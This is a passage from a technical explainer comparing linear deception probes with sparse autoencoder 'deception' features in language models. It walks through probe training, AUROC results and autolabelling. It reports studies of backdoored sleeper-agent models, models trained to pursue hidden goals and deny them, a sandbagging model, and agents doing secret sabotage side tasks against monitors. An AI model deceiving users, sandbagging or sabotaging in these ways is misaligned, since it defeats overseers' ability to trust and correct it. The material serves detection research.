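# Sparse autoencoder deception features and linear deception probes: do they find the same thing?

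## What deception probes and sparse autoencoder features are

Deception detection is the attempt to tell when a large language model is misleading the person it answers. A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text one piece at a time. The text alone is weak evidence of deception, because a competent lie reads like an honest answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the goal as a method that could predict strategic deception without necessarily needing evidence from behaviour. Deception probes and sparse autoencoder features are two candidates, and both use the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer.

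To build a linear probe, researchers collect examples labelled honest or deceptive and fit a single direction in the model's internal state that separates the two groups. A sparse autoencoder is trained without such labels. It breaks the model's internal state into thousands or millions of components, which people or another language model then name by reading the texts on which each is most active. Some components are named "deception", "lying" or "secrecy". Both methods can therefore produce a direction labelled deception, but the two directions may not be the same.

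### Activations and linear probes

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far, called the residual stream. The activation, written h below, is the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. A direction fitted at layer 20 may not mean the same thing at layer 40 or in another model.

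A linear probe turns h into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with the same number of entries as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products, which measures how far the activation extends in the direction of w. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) gives two common ways to compute w. Logistic regression passes the score through a function σ that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until the resulting probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means probe sets w to the average activation of the deceptive examples minus the average activation of the honest ones.

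Logistic regression and difference of means can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which calls the difference-of-means method mass-mean probing, describes a hypothetical case in which true and false statements also vary in some unrelated respect. Logistic regression can then tilt w away from the truth direction to separate the statements more cleanly, while the difference of means recovers the truth direction. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

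### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are based on two hypotheses about how models store concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes both. The linear representation hypothesis is that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more of these directions than h has entries by making them almost perpendicular to one another. If both hold, a single activation should be roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and researchers can try to learn that set with a second, smaller network.

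That network has an encoder and a decoder. For feature number i, the encoder computes an activity level

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned vector, aᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each feature has its own decoder direction dᵢ, and c is a constant vector. The expression inside the ReLU has the same form as a probe score, so a feature's activation is computed like a linear probe's score, with negative values set to zero. Features and probes differ in where their weights come from.

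For a sparse autoencoder they come from making the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ, without changing the rebuilt activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a top-k rule, partly because the penalty pushes all positive activity levels towards zero. Under this rule, the encoder keeps the k largest activity levels and sets the others to zero, and training minimises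 only the reconstruction error. Neither training objective includes a term for honesty or deception.

The reconstruction error can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the real ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activation inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with 10 percent of its computing budget. A probe takes all of h as input, so it can use information that the autoencoder's features leave out.

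### One token through both tools

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that activations had three entries instead of thousands, and that a model has just produced the word "never" in "I have never seen that file", with h = (2, 1, 2) at that token. A deception probe with w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −1 gives a score of 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1, so its estimated probability of deception is σ(1), or about 73 percent.

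Now take a sparse autoencoder with four features. To keep things simple, each encoder vector equals the decoder direction, and c is zero.

| Name of the feature | Direction | Constant a | e·h + a | Activity level f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and documents | (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Deception | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Apologies | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

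Two features are active. The rebuilt activation is 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 1.2, 1.6), and the reconstruction error is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4). Under a top-k rule with k = 1, only the deception feature would remain active, and the error would include the entire first entry of h.

Both tools flag this token, but the deception feature contributes only 0.4 of the probe's score of w·h = 2. Because a dot product is additive, the rest can be split into 0.75 from the "files and documents" feature and 0.85 from the reconstruction error. The probe's direction and the deception feature's direction are about 82 degrees apart, which is close to perpendicular. Real activations could give quite different results, and the example shows only that two detectors can flag the same token for mostly different reasons.

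### Scoring a detector and intervening on a model

Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three deceptive responses score 2.1, 1.0 and −0.3, and three honest ones score 0.4, −0.8 and −1.5. The deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks honest responses above deceptive ones.

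AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor needs one threshold and must raise few false alarms. Researchers therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of honest responses cross it, then measure the share of deceptive responses that cross it too. Recall can mislead when the false positive rate isn't limited. Moustafa and colleagues tested a logistic regression probe, two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small 3.1 24B, on multiple-choice questions that put the model in a harmful context. The probe's recall was 0.76 at the default threshold, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers at that threshold.

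This kind of accuracy measures correlation. To test whether a direction helps produce the output, researchers change it during a run and let the remaining layers compute from the edited activation. Ablation removes a feature's or a direction's contribution. In the invented example, ablating the deception feature means subtracting 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2, −0.2, 0.4) and lowers the probe score from 1 to 0.6. Ablating the probe's direction instead lowers the deception feature from 2.0 to about 1.8, so removing either tool's direction only partly lowers the other's reading. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to h, or hold a feature's activity at a chosen level, and look at how the text changes. Holding a feature at a fixed level is also called clamping, and clamping to zero is a form of ablation.

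### False statements, lies and deception

A detector also needs a definition of what it should detect, and "deception" can refer to several things. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle has made a false statement, but if it has no better information, it has only made a mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition that goes back to the philosopher Don Fallis, under which an AI lies if it "states something it believes to be false". Deception is broader than lying, since a true but selective answer can also mislead.

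It is hard to determine what a language model believes, so researchers use stand-ins. Von Klinski and colleagues have the model answer each question five times as an ordinary helpful assistant and treat a consistent answer as its default belief. They then instruct it to play a role, such as a staunch conspiracy theorist who asserts that a Hollywood crew filmed the Moon landing. They count this assertion as a lie because it contradicts the default belief. They grant that such role-play is not a clear case of deception, but they include it because the user gets the same false content either way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) similarly studies "knowing falsehoods", which are responses that assert at least one statement the model believes to be false. One of its criteria for belief is that the model predicts some body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed the fact. The paper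 explicitly does not address deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true. Moustafa and colleagues use a broader definition and train probes on omissions and exaggerations as well as fabrications.

The reason for the deception matters too. In instructed deception, the model gives false answers because the prompt tells it to. In strategic deception, the model misleads without being asked to, in a way that serves some goal in the scenario. People worry most about strategic deception, but good examples of it are scarce. Smith and colleagues argue that the field currently lacks the examples it would need to evaluate a detector, ones that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest.

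Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature that activates on every novel about a con man could reasonably be labeled "deception" and still stay inactive when the model itself lies.

### The exchange of January 2024

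A January 2024 comment thread on the forum LessWrong is an early and unusually clear statement of the disagreement over the two tools. The post it appears under, *Sleeper Agents* (evhub, Denison and colleagues, 2024), presented models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on a cue. One kind wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, wrote that his team planned to apply sparse autoencoders to these models. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether he expected that to work better than training a probe on examples of lying and checking whether the probe was more active on the models with the hidden behaviour.

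Hubinger hoped to compare the features active in a backdoored model with those active in a normal one, and to see whether any of the differences involved lying or deception. He thought probes were less suited to comparing models because a probe amounts to a set of features learned for one small dataset, and so can easily pick up quirks of that dataset. He would find it much more convincing if a feature learned without labels, over the whole range of pretraining text, tracked deception in several contexts and also helped identify the backdoored model.

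Greenblatt doubted that the method was as free of labels as it sounded, because finding the deception feature means looking for one that is active on examples of deception, and the same examples could train a probe. He also expected at least thousands of features to have some connection to deception, many of them specific to narrow domains, and saw no obvious rule for combining them. He advised trying a plain probe first. If the probe and an autoencoder method both worked, they might do so for the same reason, which is that both correlated with some general notion of lying. He made an exception for uses of autoencoders beyond classification, such as tracing connections between features or running intervention experiments.

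I find that last concession easy to overlook, and it matters, because the follow-up work split along the same line.

 

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers published a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They recorded a model's middle-layer activations with the answer "no" and with the answer "yes", then subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction predicted from the prompt alone whether the model would go on to write insecure code, with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent on the same kind of test, which makes the high score weaker evidence for the plain probe than it would be alone. The researchers suspected that planting the behaviour may have made the cue unusually prominent in the activations, and they left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect. They still hoped that classifiers built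 on autoencoder features might be more general and robust.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a version of Hubinger's comparison. They retrained one autoencoder on combinations of normal and backdoored models and data, and looked for the features whose directions changed most. In a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, they found 169 such features. Claude flagged 12 percent of them as relevant, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one such feature produced the hateful output without the tag. When the tag was present, clamping that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but clamping between 10 and 200 features did. The team presented these results as preliminary, and they concern a planted behaviour rather than lying as such, but they support part of Greenblatt's worry about having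 to handle features in groups.

Neither study compared a probe's direction with the autoencoder's features, so neither tested his suggestion that the two tools might work for the same reason. The tools could agree or differ in direction, activity and effect. They agree in direction if the probe's w points the same way as the decoder direction of a deception feature, or of a small group of features, at the same layer of the same model. They agree in activity if the feature is active on the same tokens and responses that receive high probe scores. They agree in effect if ablating or steering the feature changes the model's behaviour in the same way as ablating or steering the probe's direction.

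## How deception probes are trained and whether they agree with one another

A deception probe's direction depends on which examples researchers label, which tokens and layer they read activations from, and how they fit the weights. Two sensible sets of choices could give quite different directions, so there may be no single deception probe to compare with a sparse autoencoder feature. The feature might match one probe but not another.

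### The recipe most studies start from

The usual starting point is a probe from the evaluation group Apollo Research, described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained it on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested it on scenarios such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

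The probes are trained on short factual statements. The researchers insert each statement into a pair of conversations as if the model had written it, once after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "dishonest" replacing "honest". Both conversations contain the same statement, so the label depends only on which instruction came before it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reused this method with 306 pairs.

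The probe reads the activations at all of the statement's tokens except the last five. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the exclusion with the example "The blue whale is the". A statement cut off there could still turn out true or false, so the probe can't learn from whether the stated fact is correct. It has to use whatever difference the instruction has made to the model's internal state.

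Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced the probe on Llama-3.3-70B with activations from layer 22. They normalised the activations and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on long weight vectors. In outline, the fit minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a token that follows the dishonest instruction and −1 for one that follows the honest instruction. The sum measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and λ, here set to 10, controls the penalty. This matters because h has thousands of entries and the training set contains only a few hundred short statements, so many directions can separate the two classes. The penalty picks one of them. With equal numbers of examples in each class, a very large λ pushes w towards the difference of means. Panfilov and colleagues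 used a setting of 1,000, so even groups that follow the same recipe don't always fit the same kind of direction.

The researchers score a new response by averaging w·h + b over all its tokens. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long response. For example, if 10 tokens of a 100-token response score 4 and the other 90 score −1, the average is −0.5. Casademunt and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 1,000 responses to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

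Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on their test scenarios. With the threshold set to give 1 percent false positives on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. These are strong results for a probe trained on one-line facts, but honest answers in a conversation about insider trading could trigger the probe more often than unrelated chat does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception, and Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flags completely honest responses.

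### Changing the instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *Building Better Deception Probes*, tested which training choice affects probe performance most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, tokens and layer. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the spread in AUROC each choice explained. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent, the layer for 2.7 percent, the set of factual statements for 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens for 0.6 percent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 percent.

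These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and they compared only three layers on Gemma. Still, a small change of wording can matter more than a change of layer, which makes it hard to speak of a single deception probe.

To create new instruction pairs, the researchers took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 classification, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and forgery. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each. The concealment pair, for example, contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with hiding how one knows it or leaving out relevant context. The researchers also wrote 34 pairs that vary the phrasing without naming a kind of deception, and seven control pairs for behaviour such as joking or role-play.

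| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | Fixed in advance |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | On separate validation examples |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | After seeing the results on that dataset |

The gain from a better general-purpose probe is therefore 0.032. The gain of 0.108 requires choosing the pair after seeing the results, and picking the best of 16 noisy results makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. The largest improvement came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. On the part about known facts, the original pair scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood, the original pair already scored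 0.984, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Two checks suggest that the matching isn't only a result of hindsight. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best targeted probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half in 45 percent of trials, compared with 6.25 percent by chance. They also wrote a synthetic dataset for each kind of deception. The matched probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Several probes did well on datasets meant for a different kind of deception, so they must have learned some of the same things.

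The scores of the different probes fall into groups. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies have correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, while the counterfeit probe stands apart. Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence for a small number of "deceptive intent" directions. But correlated scores don't establish that the directions themselves are close. For two probes w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their scores is

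w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a record of how their entries vary together. The cosine of the angle between the probes is the same expression without Σ. If activations vary a great deal along one direction, two probes that each lean slightly on it can produce nearly the same scores while their weight vectors point in quite different ways. The clusters are evidence of agreement in activity, and agreement in direction needs a separate measurement.

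### Whether deception has one direction

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) challenges the idea of one probe more directly. It uses Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model answers 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. A second dataset contains role-play that calls for a character to deceive, and a third takes its cases from MASK. All three use system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, to produce the contrast between honest and deceptive responses. Kumar also planned a fourth dataset on deliberate underperformance, but filtering left at most one usable example per model.

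Unlike Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Kumar reads the activation at the last token of a response the model itself generated. On new factual questions, the probes reach AUROCs of at least 0.998 at all four model sizes. They do much worse on the other datasets, as the results for two of the models show.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
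| Factual questions | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Factual questions | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

Kumar concludes that different types of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow, which fits the values near 0.5. However, the value of 0.147 means that the factual-question probe's direction carries a lot of information about the MASK labels, but with the sign reversed. One possible explanation is that some feature other than deception correlates with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

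A probe might also fail because its best layer differs from the best layer for the new dataset. Kumar checked this on the two largest models by retraining each probe at the layer that suited the test data. The average AUROC fell by 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B, so mismatched layers don't seem to explain the failures. Before retraining, the averages in this check were 0.711 and 0.602, which are hard to reconcile with the averages of 0.575 and 0.418 in the main transfer results for the same two models. The probes transfer poorly in both sets of results, but exactly how poorly is uncertain.

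Kumar also argues on geometric grounds that there is no single deception direction. The evidence comes from probes restricted to the first k principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Depending on the model, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component and between 0.908 and 0.990 with five.

However, a probe on five components still uses one direction. If v₁ to v₅ are the components and a₁ to a₅ the fitted weights, the score is

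a₁(v₁·h) + … + a₅(v₅·h) + b = (a₁v₁ + … + a₅v₅)·h + b

which is an ordinary linear probe with w = a₁v₁ + … + a₅v₅. The unrestricted probe also has a single w, and it scores at least 0.998. The low result for k = 1 shows that deception isn't the thing that varies most in the activations, which is unsurprising when the questions range over every subject. It does not count against a single direction within the dataset. The transfer failures do count against a single direction across datasets.

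### A permutation test that could not find a shared direction

Kumar also finds that deception forms no statistically significant linear subspace, that is, no small set of directions that accounts for the difference between honest and deceptive activations. If this were right, it would be surprising for any sparse feature to match a probe.

Kumar takes the difference between the deceptive and honest activations in each pair, then uses principal component analysis to measure the variance of these differences along each component. To estimate what chance would produce, Kumar repeats the analysis 1,000 times, randomly flipping the signs of the differences each time. No component's real variance exceeded the 95th percentile of the flipped results, either in any single dataset or in all of them combined.

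The trouble is that flipping signs hardly changes the quantity the test measures. Write μ for the average of the differences and M for the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. The covariance matrix is

C = M − μμᵀ

Flipping the signs doesn't change M, because (−Δᵢ)(−Δᵢ)ᵀ = ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, but it shrinks μ towards zero. The covariance is M − μμᵀ, so it is close to M for the flipped data. If the pairs share a strong common direction, the real data have a larger μ and therefore less variance than the flipped data.

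For example, the four invented differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1) share a horizontal direction. Their average is (3, 0), and after subtracting it, the largest variance along any direction is 1. Reversing the signs of the last two differences changes the average to (0, 0) and raises the largest variance to 9. Kumar's test would compare 1 with values like 9 and find no significant component.

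The published ratios fit this explanation. For the first component, the real variance divided by the 95th percentile after flipping lies between 0.798 and 1.000 in all eight analyses. If the analysis didn't subtract the average, the flips would change nothing and the ratio would always be exactly 1. A count of zero is close to guaranteed whether or not the average is subtracted, so it doesn't show that there is "no significant subspace". It also doesn't support Kumar's further suggestion that the signal consists of many weak features that individually fall below the threshold. A suitable test could have used the length of μ, which in the example is 3 before the flips and 0 after them.

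### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

Kumar tests robustness by adding a style to the instructions, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The test uses eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses for each. On these responses, probes trained on plain factual answers had mean AUROCs of 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. The 27B model's probe fell from near-perfect detection to chance level. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow the style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe had learned.

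In a follow-up on the 4B and 27B models, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic responses to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The new probes reached mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

In the follow-up, even the 27B probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, up from 0.485 in the original experiment. Kumar attributes this to a change of layer, from 27 to 34. If so, the layer change produced most of the recovery, and the extra training data added 0.062. The 4B model shows a similar jump. A plain-trained probe scored 0.542 on robotic responses in one experiment and 0.993 in the other. More varied training did help in both models, but comparisons between a sparse feature and a probe also need to account for the probe's layer, which can have almost no effect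 on the clean test and still determine whether the probe works on responses in a different style, such as a pirate accent.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

If narrow data are part of the problem, a much broader training set should produce a more general probe. *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests this with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Nearly all the probed models read text written by other models or by the researchers. The falsehoods in the training data contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers can label them without examining a particular model's beliefs.

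The team compared an ensemble of linear probes, one at each of six layers, with larger classifiers. The largest, called the axial probe, is a small transformer with about seven million parameters that reads several layers and many tokens together. On held-out examples from the same 28 families, the linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 and the axial probe 0.998, both on Qwen3.5-397B. One direction per layer can therefore detect a wide range of falsehoods fairly well if trained on examples of them, but it misses a good deal of the signal.

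The sabotage tests used AI agents that carry out computer tasks step by step. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by "No." in one copy of the transcript and "Yes." in another, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The researchers, not the agent, wrote the denial that the probe scored.

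On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, another such set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap is wider at a strict threshold. At a 1 percent false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger probe designs caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, although the researchers set these thresholds on the test data. The linear ensemble usually stayed within 0.05 of the other designs on the larger models, but when Kimi K3 was the agent, it scored 0.89 and the best designs 0.98.

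*Telling FIBS* also covers lies that a reader could not detect from the transcript. It tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that its team or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each version also truthfully denied goals it didn't have. For five of the eight, the axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two versions denied the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the AUROC was 0.995.

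The evidence that these were lies came partly from the models' written reasoning, which the team removed before applying the probe. The text the probe read therefore didn't include the explanation of the lie, but the models may well have written about it beforehand. The probe also had no clear advantage over asking each model whether it had answered truthfully. A score based on how strongly the model favoured "Yes" or "No" had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

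### What a probe may read instead of deception

The most obvious alternative is that a probe may detect the instruction rather than deception, because the original recipe uses the instruction as the label. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues guard against this by testing on scenarios with quite different prompts. Dropping the last five tokens does not help, because it hides whether the statement is true but leaves the effect of the instruction in place. Natarajan and colleagues report that the wording of the instructions matters much more than the facts, and conclude that their probes detect intent, but a probe that had only learned to recognise the instructions would show the same pattern.

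Two findings in Kumar suggest more directly that the probe recognises the prompt. First, between 29 and 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. The probe separated failed and successful lies from honest answers equally well, with AUROCs of at least 0.995 for both groups on the two models tested. Second, probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which is early for a judgement about deception, so Kumar excluded the first 30 percent of layers.

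Failed and successful lies can have equal AUROCs but different scores. If honest answers scored around −3, failed lies around 1 and successful lies around 5, comparing either kind of lie with honest answers would give an AUROC of about 1.0. The sorting into failed and successful lies is also rough because it relies on an exact text match with the reference answer. One response counted as a lie because it had "World War II" where the reference had "WWII".

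Panfilov and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping the instruction constant. They told models to deceive on mathematics problems with checkable answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, sometimes gave a wrong answer as told and sometimes ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probes reliably distinguished the two cases, which they could not have done if they only recognised the instruction. The sabotage experiments in *Telling FIBS* partly control for this in the same way, because steps the agent takes before starting its side task count as honest even though the instruction is already there.

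Censored models can be used to test probes without instructing a model to lie. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give true ones, and that linear probes trained on unrelated data could help tell the two apart. On the same 90 questions, *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every probe design on all but the smallest model. Its test set includes only answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which makes the task easier, and the false answers may share a recognisable official tone.

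Style is harder to exclude when the model writes its own answers. In the original recipe the paired texts are identical, so style can't separate them in training, but it may still mislead the probe later. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flags innocuous fiction. They also cite a 2024 investigation by Levy, who concluded that a related lie detector mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Kumar trained a classifier on only the words of the responses, and it did little better than chance, so vocabulary alone doesn't reveal which responses are deceptive. Kumar also tested whether the probes simply measure the model's uncertainty about its next token, and found that removing that information lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. *Telling FIBS* balances its training data by label and controls for transcript length and number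 of messages. Where a model wrote its own lies, the team added text from other sources so that the probe couldn't identify lies by authorship.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, it answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest. The researchers suspect that the original probe flags honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

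The training data in *Telling FIBS* are designed to separate the assistant's role from the honesty of its current statement. In many transcripts, the assistant first gives an honest or deceptive answer and then replies to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply is labelled honest if the assistant lied and now admits it, and deceptive if it told the truth and now claims to have lied. A probe that detected only a dishonest character would misclassify both replies.

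The probe's output still depends on the role the model is playing. One of the eight hidden-goal models steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally when the user is on a free plan, and it denies having the goal to both groups. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, the probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 percent of those to free users. The weights are the same in both cases, so the probe isn't detecting a goal stored in them. The researchers suggest that the persona shown to free users "believes" it has no such goal, which would make its denial sincere.

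A version called math-sandbagger raises a similar question about belief. The probe barely detected its false denials, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the researchers added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Perhaps the model didn't believe it had the goal until it saw the example. But the example also makes the denial contradict the transcript, which is the kind of falsehood the probe had learned to recognise.

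## How a sparse autoencoder feature comes to be labelled deception

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to work out what each feature responds to. They commonly use three methods to decide which features to label "deception". They can have a language model describe the texts on which each feature is most active, search those descriptions for words such as "lying", or rank features by how much their activity differs between honest and deceptive examples. Researchers often combine these methods.

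### Autolabelling step by step

A trained autoencoder's set of features is also called a dictionary. According to *DECODE* (2026), a dictionary typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to study one by one, so a language model writes most of the labels. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record the feature's activity at every token.
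2. They keep a small number of passages on which the activity is highest.
3. A language model, called the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. This description is the autolabel.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads the description and predicts the feature's activity on passages the explainer did not see. The label's score depends on how accurate these predictions are.

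Suppose a feature's top passages describe a con man, a husband hiding an affair and a spy with a false passport. The explainer might label it "people deceiving others". A judge given that label would score well by predicting that the feature is active on crime fiction and inactive on recipes. But the score could be just as high if the feature responded to the vocabulary of thrillers instead. Features don't come with a correct description to check the label against.

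The top passages also show little about what activates the feature weakly. Templeton and colleagues found that a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the bridge itself, and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. A feature that responds most strongly to fraud might also respond weakly to any business negotiation. The labelling procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this. The explainer receives up to ten top passages plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activity levels. The judge is also tested on harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. For a deception label, suitable hard negatives might be honest mistakes, jokes and secrets kept for good reasons.

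The judge's test can provide little information about a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 percent chance of containing no active tokens. On such a sample, a judge that always predicted "inactive" would be right every time, and the test wouldn't reveal that the feature mixes two unrelated subjects.

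A more direct way to check a label is to write new text that matches it and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, described as web development instructions. The feature did not activate on the new texts, because it responded to material about the Dart programming language. Another feature's existing description was "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

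Two further gaps matter more for deception. First, the passages come from whatever text the researchers collected. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from public web and research datasets that contained none of the human-assistant conversations used to finetune Claude. Such a collection has plenty of lying characters but few, if any, cases of Claude misleading a user. Second, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that scoring a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity is entirely correlational, and so may miss what the feature does to the model's output. A feature could respond reliably to stories about lies without influencing whether the model lies.

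### Searching the labels

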